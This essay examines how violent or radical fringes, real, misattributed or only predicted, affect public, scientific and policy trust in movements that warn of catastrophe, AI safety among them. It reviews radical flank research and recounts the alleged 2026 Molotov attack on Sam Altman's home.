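# How fear of violent fringes affects the credibility of movements that warn of catastrophe

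## What counts as a violent fringe, and whose trust is at stake

Catastrophe-focused political movements organise to prevent a vast or irreversible harm that their members believe is coming, such as nuclear war, environmental collapse or human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). They need other people to believe them before the harm arrives, so a reputation for fanaticism can damage them badly. Outsiders often judge these movements by their most extreme members, and sometimes by extremists who belong to another cause or do not exist.

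Four movements supply most of the cases. Environmentalists campaign against pollution, the loss of species and climate change. Anti-nuclear activists oppose nuclear weapons, nuclear power or both. Animal rights activists want people to stop using animals for food, clothing and experiments. They are a useful comparison because they allege a grave wrong that is already happening, rather than a future disaster. AI safety advocates fear that companies will build systems more capable than any person and then lose control of them, which could kill everyone. Many people oppose AI for other reasons. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) lists job loss and environmental harm, along with loss of control and existential risk, among the concerns of lawful critics.

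### Radical aims and radical tactics

A group can be radical in its aims or its methods. Someone who petitions for a worldwide ban on advanced AI has a radical aim, while someone who burns down an office over a planning dispute uses a radical method. A movement's radical flank is the part that goes further than the rest in either respect. The movement's moderates use lawful or widely accepted means, so a peaceful campaigner for total abolition can belong to the radical flank because of their aim while using the same methods as moderates. The violent fringe is a narrower category, made up of people in or near a movement who use, threaten or endorse violence for its cause.

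In March 2026, a march called Stop the AI Race brought between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to the San Francisco office of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The marchers carried placards and called for a pause in AI development, which is about as large a demand as anyone can make of an industry.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effects of a group's aims and tactics separately in an experiment with more than 1,100 participants. Each participant read about a fictional animal rights group that had either a moderate aim (better conditions on factory farms) or a radical one (ending all human consumption of animals). Its methods, which were varied separately, were either peaceful (marches and teach-ins) or radical (blocking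 traffic, dousing streets with blood and entrails, and some advocacy of violence against farmers). Radical methods cut average support for the group from 3.94 to 2.99 on the study's scale. The radical aim cut it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice as much. A group with an extreme demand will therefore probably have less support even if it behaves peacefully, and when a movement's unpopularity is blamed on its violent members, its demands may also be a cause.

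Critics sometimes confuse radical aims with violent tactics, such as firebombing, when a movement demands a law, since states enforce laws by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction by AI, has called on governments to back limits on AI with force if they must. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he also argues that terrorism serves political goals worse than nonviolence does. A call for state enforcement is a radical aim, which people can debate as they would any other policy.

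How radical a group is also depends on the audience. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Haines defines radicalism and moderation by the legitimacy that outside audiences grant to a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics. By this definition, a judge could consider a sit-in radical even if a student considers it moderate.

### From sit-ins to attacks on people

Most protest is legal, but civil disobedience openly breaks the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the philosopher John Rawls's account as the most widely accepted. He defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law by people who want to change a law or policy and who accept the legal consequences. Anti-nuclear activists who trespass on a military base and wait for arrest fit this definition well. Tree-spiking doesn't, because saboteurs usually hammer metal into the trunks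 in secret, and their main purpose is to stop loggers from cutting the trees rather than to address the public. The practice has also injured people. Marcou (2021), in *Violence, communication, and civil disobedience*, argues that an attack on a person can never count as civil disobedience, while targeted and symbolic damage to property sometimes can.

Americans do not judge forms of protest quite as philosophers do. They reject blocking traffic, a textbook case of civil disobedience, almost as widely as rioting. In the October 2025 survey behind YouGov's *Which forms of protests are Americans most and least likely to find*, 82% of respondents rejected blocking traffic, 86% rioting and 89% defacing property, while 90% accepted signing a petition. Americans are more accepting of lawbreaking in the abstract. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), 29% said that citizens can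 sometimes justifiably break the law to hold their government to account, while 13% said the same of violence.

### Is damage to property violence?

Activists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, and the answer decides who belongs to a violent fringe at all.

Part of the case for counting property destruction as violence is philosophical. Classical liberals regard a person's property as an extension of the person. John Locke added the practical worry that a thief's victim has no reason to suppose that a man who takes his liberty will stop there. Activists who favour the broad definition argue more from consequences. Many onlookers already use the word that way, and arguing about definitions will not win back someone who has just watched a building burn. Owners may lawfully use proportionate force to defend their property, so a raid on it can turn into a fight. Arsonists also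 cannot be sure that a building is empty. In 1970, as Marcou recounts, four opponents of the Vietnam War set off a bomb at a university after hours and killed a researcher who was working late. They had not meant to hurt anyone, but detractors used the death to dismiss the anti-war movement.

Some groups use the broad definition in their own rules, counting property damage as violence. The protest group Stop AI does this, and so does the German climate group Ende Gelände, whose participants pledge not to damage machines or infrastructure, according to the climate writer Andreas Malm, quoted in the Sydney Review of Books.

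One argument against calling property damage "violence" is that it blurs a distinction. English has no other short word for hurting people, so anyone who also uses "violence" for a smashed window has to explain each time that nobody was hurt. Destructive acts also differ from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts burning one's own draft card with burning a cross to intimidate Black or Jewish people. Some philosophers therefore treat property damage as a third category, neither violent nor nonviolent, that needs its own assessment. Others count minor damage as nonviolent when it clearly conveys the protesters' message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Quaker Theology's *Questions for the Movement* describes a similar split among peace activists. Followers of Gandhi and Martin Luther King treat nonviolence as a goal in itself, while followers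 of the Berrigans, Catholic priests who burned draft files during the Vietnam War, treat property damage as a question of tactics.

Climate activists have recently challenged the limits of nonviolence more forcefully. In *Non-Violence in the face of Violence*, Donald interviews the climate scientist Rose Abramoff, who would redefine nonviolence to include destroying specific property that itself does violence to present or future generations. Malm's book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* urges the movement to go beyond absolute nonviolence, without claiming that sabotage is nonviolent. *On Andreas Malm's How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2024) calls the book the most prominent case for sabotage.

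Security specialists are no more consistent. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* covers the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front, two loose networks of saboteurs. It attributes more than 189 acts of vandalism and arson over three decades to them, but no deaths. One attack, in 1998, did $12 million of damage to a Colorado ski resort. The article describes the two networks as responsible for a wave of "eco-terrorism" and, in the same paragraph, as careful to be nonviolent.

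When trust is at issue, the safer definition of violence is the broad one, which includes property destruction. Only 7% of Americans told PRRI (2026) that damaging or destroying property is a justified form of protest. The poll did not ask whether such damage is violence, so it cannot settle the word's meaning, but it does suggest that a movement gains little by pointing out that its arsonists hurt no one. Burning an empty lodge is still very different, morally and legally, from shooting its owner, so an honest account of any attack has to specify whether it harmed people or only property.

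People also stretch the word "violence" to cover acts by people they dislike. In a 1969 survey of American men, documented in ICPSR's *Justifying Violence*, more than half called draft-card burning violence, and more than half did not say the same of police shooting looters. The pattern persists in an April 2026 survey of 2,000 adults, reported in Good Authority's *Democrats and Republicans disagree on what political violence even is* (2026). In that survey, 93% of each party agreed that assaulting a politician or official is political violence, but Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to also call occupying a space in protest political violence. A movement can therefore seem violent to part of the public even if nobody in it has hurt anyone or damaged property.

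### Real, misattributed and predicted fringes

The Earth Liberation Front was a real fringe of environmentalism, since its members burned buildings for the movement's cause. More recent cases involve AI. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, who allegedly wrote in a manifesto of setting an example to others. By July the court had only set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

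Threats of violence also count. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) relays an account in *The Atlantic* of Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI who allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders and then disappeared in November 2025. Callers warned police that he had threatened to kill OpenAI employees, and the company locked down its San Francisco offices. If he made that threat, it alone places him in the violent fringe, whether or not he meant to act on it.

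Other attacks are attributed to the wrong movement. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society that ended with his arrest in 1996. He wanted to free human beings from technology and saw any benefit to nature as secondary, yet Lubrano notes that analysts have often classified him as an environmentalist. HSToday reports that a Mexican group that sent mail bombs to nanotechnology researchers has falsely claimed responsibility for several murders in the United States. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* raises the possibility that opponents might stage an attack and blame safety advocates, who would struggle to prove their innocence. Often the motive is unclear. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and it was uncertain whether the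 shooter cared about AI at all. No comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks exists, so even careful analysts are working from incomplete records.

A third kind of fringe exists only in forecasts. In 2017 the writer Jamie Bartlett predicted in *Foreign Policy* that the next wave of extremists would be "green". HSToday treats the forecast as sound, pointing to fiercer rhetoric online and to small militant groups. Yet the most prominent environmental organisations in Europe and the United States have kept to mass protest and civil disobedience. Such a forecast can damage a movement's reputation years before anyone can check it, while the movement's members have no violent act to condemn.

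### Why warnings of catastrophe draw suspicion

Such forecasts come easily because the warnings seem to give a fanatic reasons for violence. If everyone may die, almost any smaller harm seems tolerable by comparison. When the deadline is short, waiting for slow legislatures looks like surrender. Kirchner's friends said he was under strain because he believed that smarter-than-human AI was close and would almost certainly end human life. He reportedly said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". RealClearMarkets concludes that the apocalyptic framing of AI risk may itself have become dangerous.

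That conclusion overlooks that enormous stakes justify violence only if violence would reduce the danger. AI safety advocates who condemn violence mostly argue that it would increase the danger. Lubrano also warns critics that officials who treat lawful objections to technology as a security threat strengthen the most radical factions' story. Animal rights activists attract similar suspicion even though they warn of no deadline, so the size of an alleged wrong seems to be enough to provoke it.

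### The public, scientists and policymakers

A movement's credibility with the public means public support for it. Simpson and colleagues measured this by asking people how much they identified with a group and supported it. In a second experiment, they asked whether people would sign the group's petition or attend its event. People can share a movement's worry without supporting the movement, so a poll on climate change doesn't measure support for climate activists. Public support matters partly for its own sake and partly because changes in law often follow it.

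Scientists may grant credibility first by taking a warning seriously enough to test it, and then by agreeing to sign a statement, share a platform or work with the people who issued it. A cautious researcher can do the first in private and refuse the second. Scientists are also sometimes the targets of violence, as the nanotechnology researchers in Mexico were, and their response to a warning then reflects fear as well as judgement. Much of the relevant work on AI safety goes on inside companies, and *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* makes the speculative but plausible prediction that after an outbreak of violence the laboratories would keep anyone sympathetic to safety concerns away from their leaders.

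Policymakers can offer a movement access, votes and laws, roughly in ascending order of value. A minister can meet campaigners every month and change nothing. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* says extreme groups become an easy straw man for politicians and regulators who want to resist change. The same groups can also make moderates look like more desirable negotiating partners. After a firebombing, a hostile legislator might use the attack as an excuse to cancel a meeting with moderates, while a sympathetic one might see it as a reason to go ahead.

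## The radical flank effect: when extremists help or harm moderates

Sociologists call the effect of a movement's radicals on its moderates a radical flank effect, which is positive if it helps the moderates and negative if it harms them. Haines, who coined the phrase, counts effects on the moderates' reputation as well as on what they achieve. Researchers have looked for the effect in the finances of civil rights groups, in online experiments and in the history of revolutions. They have found positive effects, negative effects and sometimes none.

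### From a remark about feminists to a theory

Jo Freeman, an American political scientist and feminist, introduced the term "radical flank" in *The Politics of Women's Liberation* (1975). She applied it to revolutionary women's groups and observed that other feminists "could appear respectable" beside them. A woman asking for equal pay would alarm people less if they had just heard another woman call for the end of the family.

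Haines took up the idea in a 1984 article and then in a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream* (1988). Many people believed that militant Black activists had provoked a "white backlash" that hurt the moderate civil rights groups. If so, the moderates should have lost donors as the militants became more prominent. To test this, Haines collected figures on the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, counting money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, gives Haines's ranking of the organisations, from the National Urban League, the most moderate, through the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical.

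Donors kept supporting the moderate groups, whose outside income generally rose from 1957. The whole movement's income grew dramatically during the 1960s, but after 1965 outside income generally fell for the two most radical groups, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income. Activists still cite this result, and Waging Nonviolence (2022) offers it as a precedent for Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads.

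According to Morgan, Haines had to estimate or do without 46% of the income figures. Two of the groups refused to disclose their finances fully, but his figures for the moderates, which matter most to the argument, were much more complete.

A bigger problem is that donations could have risen for other reasons. Someone who had just seen police in Birmingham, Alabama, set dogs on marchers might have sent money to the NAACP without thinking about militants. The later fall in the radicals' income gives Haines's argument some support, because general sympathy for the movement should have raised their income too. But donors may have punished the radicals by withholding money without giving it to moderates instead.

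Most of the groups whose income Haines studied were only mildly radical. The most radical on his scale was the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. Morgan points out that Haines left the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers out of the income figures, even though his argument relied on their growing appeal. The funding data are therefore better evidence about the effects of sit-ins and marches than about those of a violent fringe.

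### How radicals could help

The simplest mechanism is contrast. Most people have no fixed scale for how extreme a protest group is, so they compare it with whatever other groups come to mind. After a story about activists who throw stones at cars, a march with placards seems tame. Onlookers then identify with the marchers more easily, and people tend to support groups they identify with.

Radicals can strengthen moderates' bargaining position even if nobody's opinion of the moderates improves. When radicals create or threaten a crisis, the official or company they target wants it to stop but doesn't want to reward them, and so makes a deal with someone whose demands are milder. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supply chain Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples turned for help to the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund.

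Haines explained the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 in a similar way. The laws met long-standing demands of moderate groups at a time when many Black Americans seemed to be losing patience with gradual, legal methods. This may be right, but some radicals came too late to influence these laws. Morgan names the Black Panthers among the groups whose violence or threats supposedly moved legislators, but the Panthers formed only in 1966.

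Radicals also attract attention, some of which may reach moderates. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a University of Hamburg blog post, suggests that radical and moderate climate groups highlight the same grievances, so everyone can benefit from the coverage radicals generate. This works only if journalists cover the grievance, and after a violent attack they may cover little except the attacker.

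### How radicals could do harm

Contamination, which psychologists call assimilation, is the reverse of contrast. It happens when people who see a movement as a single group let their opinion of its worst members affect their opinion of the rest. The same attack can produce either effect, depending largely on whether people think of the extremists and the moderates as separate groups. Moderates therefore benefit from being seen as separate, while their opponents gain by linking them to the extremists.

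Backlash damages the cause directly. Voters who are angry about a riot may turn against the policy the rioters wanted, or elect politicians who oppose it, so moderates can lose even if nobody blames them for the riot.

A third danger is repression. Violence by a few people makes it easier for a government to justify surveillance, arrests and bans that also affect peaceful members of the movement. Some governments have exploited this by sending agents to provoke peaceful movements into violence.

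Officials also have a principled reason to refuse the kind of bargain Haines described. Giving moderates concessions whenever someone on their side commits an attack would encourage more attacks. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning even though it hurts his own side. He thinks it makes sense for society to penalise factions that seem to benefit from violence, because their leaders could otherwise send out assassins and then disown them.

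The political scientist Devashree Gupta combined several of these mechanisms in a simple model with two decisions. Moderates choose whether to set themselves apart from the radicals, and then the authorities choose whether to make concessions. If the moderates have kept their distance and the authorities concede, only the moderates gain. If the authorities refuse, they suppress the whole movement if they are strong, and the radicals take it over if they are weak. The same attack could therefore help moderates in one country and ruin them in another, so research is unlikely to find one answer that fits every case.

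### Experiments with invented protest groups

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who hears about the radicals, so any later difference in attitudes to the moderates must come from what people heard or from chance, which statistical tests can assess. Simpson and colleagues were the first to study radical flanks this way. Their 1,116 American participants read about an animal rights group that used either peaceful or radical methods. They all then read the same description of a second, moderate group, whose members sang, chanted and made speeches outside farms and company offices. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had first read about radical methods, and 5.01 among the others.

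The team repeated the test with 1,656 people and two climate groups. This time the radicals damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 among people who read about these attacks and 69 among people who read about peaceful methods. Willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event was also higher, at 53 compared with 49.

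These gains are small. Psychologists often measure an effect by *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The gain in support for the moderates works out to about 0.14 in both experiments. At that size, a random person who had read about radical methods would support the moderates more strongly than a random person from the other condition about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, radical methods also reduced support for the radicals themselves by about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates.

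Radical aims, unlike radical methods, had no significant effect on support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to their stated aims. The averages for each combination of aim and method suggest a complication, though.

| Experiment and aim of the other group | Support for moderates after reading about peaceful methods | Support for moderates after reading about radical methods |
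|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (1 to 7): better farm conditions | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Animal rights (1 to 7): no human use of animals | 5.12 | 5.17 |
| Climate (0 to 100): phase out fossil fuels over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Climate (0 to 100): end fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

The moderates gained most when the radicals used extreme methods for a modest aim. When the radicals' aim was also extreme, the gain almost vanished in the animal rights experiment and halved in the climate one. Neither difference was statistically significant, so both may be due to chance. But the violent fringe of a movement that warns of catastrophe usually has an extreme aim as well as extreme methods, so the movement's moderates may gain even less than the small average gain.

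*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two similar experiments with different results. In the first, 485 British participants read an invented news story about protests against a university that had cut back on sustainable food. Some read that both protest groups were peaceful, some that both were violent, and some that the larger group was peaceful while the smaller one harassed people and injured a security guard. Support for the peaceful larger group averaged 4.12 out of 7 when the smaller group was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. This effect (*d* = 0.50) was more than three times the size of the one Simpson and colleagues found.

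The participants were unusually sympathetic, however, with fewer than 7% scoring at or below the midpoint on a measure of environmental concern. They also rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when it appeared beside a violent one (*d* = 0.25), whereas Simpson's participants rated their moderates as less extreme. Both teams found that moderates benefited, but the contrast explanation neatly fits only Simpson's results.

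The second experiment by Dasch and colleagues involved 455 Americans and a protest against fracking. The violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. The peaceful group's gain in support from appearing beside a violent group was too small to distinguish from chance (*d* = 0.16). The violent group lost support when it appeared beside peaceful protesters rather than another violent group (*d* = 0.54). Participants with strong environmental sympathies gave the peaceful group about half a point more support when the other group was violent, while participants with little sympathy gave it no more. The researchers could not show that these two audiences really differed, but the pattern makes sense, because somebody who opposes a ban on fracking has little reason to support even its peaceful advocates.

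The strongest evidence against a positive effect comes from France. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published before data collection) with a representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and the reductions were larger for more extreme actions. A more moderate climate group did not benefit.

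If the researchers split their sample evenly, each of the five groups had about 1,600 people, enough to easily detect a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues reported. The French sample was also nationally representative, while Simpson's participants came from a pool of online workers. Americans and the French may also react differently. Taken together, the experiments suggest that moderates can expect a small benefit from a radical flank at best, and mostly from people who already sympathize with them.

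### What happens to the cause

A moderate group might gain supporters even as support for its cause falls. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on reactions to extreme protest, including blocked highways and vandalism, by movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme methods. In five, they also supported its central cause less. Their prior ideology made little difference.

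The dilemma in the title is that the actions that win publicity also lose support. Feinberg told PsyPost, in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, that extreme protests against Donald Trump even made people more willing to support him. Participants thought extreme actions were immoral and felt less connected to the people who took them.

A 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues combined many experiments in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests and rated the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest increased support (*d* = 0.25). Violent protest had an average effect of −0.04, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.12, so the true effect could be a small loss, a small gain or nothing. These results suggest that movements that turn violent lose the benefit of peaceful protest, but leave open whether such movements end up worse off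 than if they had done nothing.

Recent studies of climate protest also find that extreme tactics hurt opinions of the activists more than support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. Reading about the blockade turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found that people disliked mass obstruction but did not significantly change their views of the activists' goals. Simpson and colleagues also found no loss of support for climate policy or animal welfare.

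The French experiment, which had by far the most participants, contradicts all three on this point. Studies with 178 or 511 participants can easily miss a modest loss, so their finding of "no evidence of harm to the cause" is weak reassurance. A reasonable reading is that extreme protest reliably damages the group that carries it out, and that the damage to the cause is smaller and less certain.

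Dahlum and colleagues, in *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in 2019. Participants strongly preferred nonviolent movements, mainly because they thought nonviolence was morally right rather than more effective. A violent fringe that argues that violence works therefore doesn't address most people's main objection to it.

In four experiments with 447 to 466 participants each, Orazani, Wohl and Leidner found that outsiders were more willing to support violence by a movement that had first tried nonviolence and failed (*Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*). Two of the experiments concerned an imaginary movement in Bhutan, and people may be less supportive of violence in their own city.

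### Protests that really happened

A few researchers have studied real groups and news stories rather than invented ones. For a week in November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 1,415 people from across the country, taken before and after the disruption. Within two weeks, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate environmental group, and supported it more.

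This is good evidence that a positive effect can happen outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence of cause than an experiment provides. People were not randomly assigned to hear about the M25 protest, and anyone in the country could have heard about it, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. Surveying the same people twice controls for things that stay constant, such as their age or upbringing, but not for other events between the two surveys. The United Nations held its annual climate conference that month, and following it could by itself have led someone to notice Just Stop Oil and warm to Friends of the Earth. The M25 protesters also hurt nobody and set nothing on fire, so the finding may not apply to violent groups.

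Michael Dickens makes a more general version of this complaint in *Do protests work*, his review of the best evidence on protest. Most studies of real protests cannot show whether protests raised support for a cause or happened because people already supported it. He therefore prefers studies that compare places with unexpected rain on the day of a protest to places that stayed dry. Rain keeps protesters at home, and whether it falls on a given day has nothing to do with local politics, so if the two groups later vote differently, the protest probably caused the difference.

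Omar Wasow applied this method to violent protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that they backfired at the polls. Dickens rates the quality of the evidence as medium. Dasch and colleagues summarize the study as finding that violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans and shifted public debate from civil rights to social control.

Wasow and Haines studied the same decade and reached opposite conclusions, but both could be right. Fear could have led white liberals to donate to the NAACP and white conservatives to vote against its goals. A movement that judged its position by donations alone would have missed the conservative reaction.

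Other studies of real events are just as divided. According to Dasch and colleagues, an unexpected riot during protests in Barcelona reduced support for the movement behind the protests. Farrer and Klein (2022) found that Green parties received fewer votes in places near acts of environmental sabotage. This second finding is the most relevant to how a violent fringe harms a movement that warns of catastrophe, because it concerns real sabotage and real votes, though areas that attract saboteurs may also differ politically from other areas.

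A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests found that conservatives were more likely to support the protesters' main policy goals if they lived near a mixture of peaceful and violent protest. *The Consequences of Violent and Nonviolent Black Lives Matter Protests* (2024) argues that violence can help such a movement by emphasising the contrast with its peaceful members, but also has drawbacks.

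### Campaigns with armed or terrorist fringes

Political scientists who study revolutions have the best data on serious violence. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with very large aims, such as overthrowing a government or expelling an occupying power. Some took place alongside an armed struggle for the same cause. They found no general direct effect of these armed flanks on whether the peaceful campaign succeeded, and their case studies included examples of both help and harm. But campaigns with an armed flank tended to attract fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants were less likely to succeed.

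Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2021) concluded that nonviolent campaigns made more progress when their fringes committed terrorism. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023), in *Violence, What is It Good for*, similarly argue that repeated waves of rioting raise the chance that protesters win, because each wave uses up more of a regime's resources and will.

None of these findings is very secure. Dworschak (2023), in *Replicating and assessing evidence on nonviolent effectiveness*, re-examined the best-known result in this field, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. He reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to the choice of variables and to cases that the researchers might have overlooked. Historians and journalists record some uprisings much better than others, so a campaign that a regime crushed in its first week may never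 enter the data. Chenoweth and Schock drew their 106 campaigns from the same collection, so their work has the same problem.

Even if fringe terrorism does help some campaigns, the lesson for a movement that warns of catastrophe is limited. A campaign against a dictator can win by making the country ungovernable, without persuading the dictator of anything. A movement that warns that a technology could kill everyone needs other people to believe the warning and to keep enforcing restrictions for decades after the protests have ended. A frightened government can make concessions to stop a bombing campaign without believing the warning.

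### Have researchers buried the evidence that violence works?

Some people distrust the whole literature. In the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, one critic argued that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works, and no reviewer wants to approve one. The critic also said that successful violent groups frighten people out of calling them violent. Another complaint in the same discussion, about history, was that violent revolutionaries tend to hide or excuse what they did, while peaceful ones are proud of how they won. The sociologist Frances Fox Piven has made a related point about activists who protect a nonviolent image and scholars who sympathise with them.

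The charge of publication bias is partly right. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, conceded some bias in a discussion of its report *Protest movements*. It replied that all five studies it had found on protest and voting reported a positive effect in at least some cases, and that this would be extremely unlikely by chance. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because if journals reject papers that find no effect, the published studies will agree whatever the truth is.

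Researchers do publish evidence in favour of violence. Belgioioso and colleagues published evidence that terrorism can help a campaign, and Simpson and colleagues published evidence that stone-throwing can help moderates. Preregistration also makes it harder to leave an unwelcome result out of a study. Before their climate experiment, Simpson and colleagues registered two opposing predictions, that the radicals would help the moderates and that they would hurt them.

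Conclusions should be modest because doubt remains. One participant in the same discussion, who had reviewed the research, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. These estimates fit the evidence better than the confident claims on either side.

### From blocked roads to attacks on people

Most of the experiments describe disruption, vandalism or scuffles, and the worst injury in any of them is to a fictional security guard. None describes anything like the killings by Basque separatists who opposed the Lemóniz nuclear plant in Spain, or a firebomb at the home of a scientist who experiments on animals. The French results suggest that the losses grow as the action becomes more extreme. Nobody has tested whether the moderates' gain from contrast would also grow, or would disappear in the public revulsion after a murder.

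Timing is another weakness. Participants usually read about the radicals, then about the moderates, and answer questions within minutes. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours contrast, and that a longer gap might lead people to blend the two groups. They found a trace of this blending in their own data. Part of the moderates' gain came from participants' belief that other people supported the moderates, and after the researchers controlled for that belief, the remaining direct effect of radical methods was negative.

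The experiments also ensure that every participant reads a calm paragraph about a moderate group that lobbies, petitions and holds peaceful rallies. After a real attack, journalists and opponents decide whether to mention the moderates at all and how closely to link them to the attacker. Testori's *Do Words Matter* (2026) found that both media framing and activists' tactics were associated with how people evaluated climate activism, and that these evaluations were associated with people's willingness to bear a cost for climate action. Environmentalists may also start at a disadvantage. In an experiment in the Netherlands, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found that people supported the same protest action more when the protesters criticised environmental policy than when they favoured it.

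A young movement is especially unlikely to get a fair hearing. British adults had known of Friends of the Earth for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, so they could contrast the two. Many people have never heard of any AI safety organisation. If the first thing they learn about the subject is that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at an executive's house, they know of no moderates who could benefit from the comparison.

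Finally, almost all of this research is about the general public. The laws Haines studied and the campaign data show what governments did but little about whom officials trusted, and none of the experiments tested scientists. Public approval may be a poor substitute for such evidence. *Protests and persuasion*, a study of nonviolent tactics in the United States, found a mismatch between approval of a tactic and positive responses on legitimacy measures related to congressional hearings and media attention.

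## Guilt by association: what one attacker shows about a movement

An attacker damages a movement's reputation only if people connect the two, and a slight connection can be enough. Guilt by association means judging a group or an idea by the acts of someone linked to it, without evidence that the link caused the acts. The link may be formal membership, a shared belief, or just an account on the same website.

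People who blame a movement for an attack often mean that someone in it incited the attacker. Incitement means urging someone to act, so the evidence is what that person said or wrote. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments can punish a speaker for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), a case about a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi, the Supreme Court held that belonging to a group does not by itself make someone liable for other members' violence. The group must have unlawful aims, and the person must have intended to further them.

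"Stochastic terrorism" is a looser charge. The phrase, which an anonymous blogger popularised in 2011, describes public rhetoric that makes violence by a stranger more likely, although nobody can predict who will act or when. The speaker may never mention violence. Since this is a claim about probability, the evidence has to come from comparing attack rates among people who have and haven't heard the rhetoric.

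An attack doesn't show that the attacker's ideas are false, though some people conclude that it does. Whether companies could lose control of an advanced AI depends on how such systems work, not on how the people who fear that outcome behave.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say he attacked Altman's home before dawn on April 10, 2026, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. When police arrested him, he was carrying a document entitled "Your Last Warning", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). In it he allegedly argued against AI, called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives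 and investors, and admitted trying to kill Altman. In a closing letter to Altman, he allegedly wrote that if Altman lived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama allegedly emailed a version of the document to his former college that day. The document discussed "our impending extinction", according to the criminal complaint quoted in the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with* (2026).

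That phrase led reporters to PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. It runs a server on Discord, a chat platform, that anyone can join. Moreno-Gama had joined about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous. PauseAI added that he had no role in the group and had not attended events or joined campaigns. It banned him after the attack. A moderator started deleting his messages, which was standard practice with a ban, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might want them.

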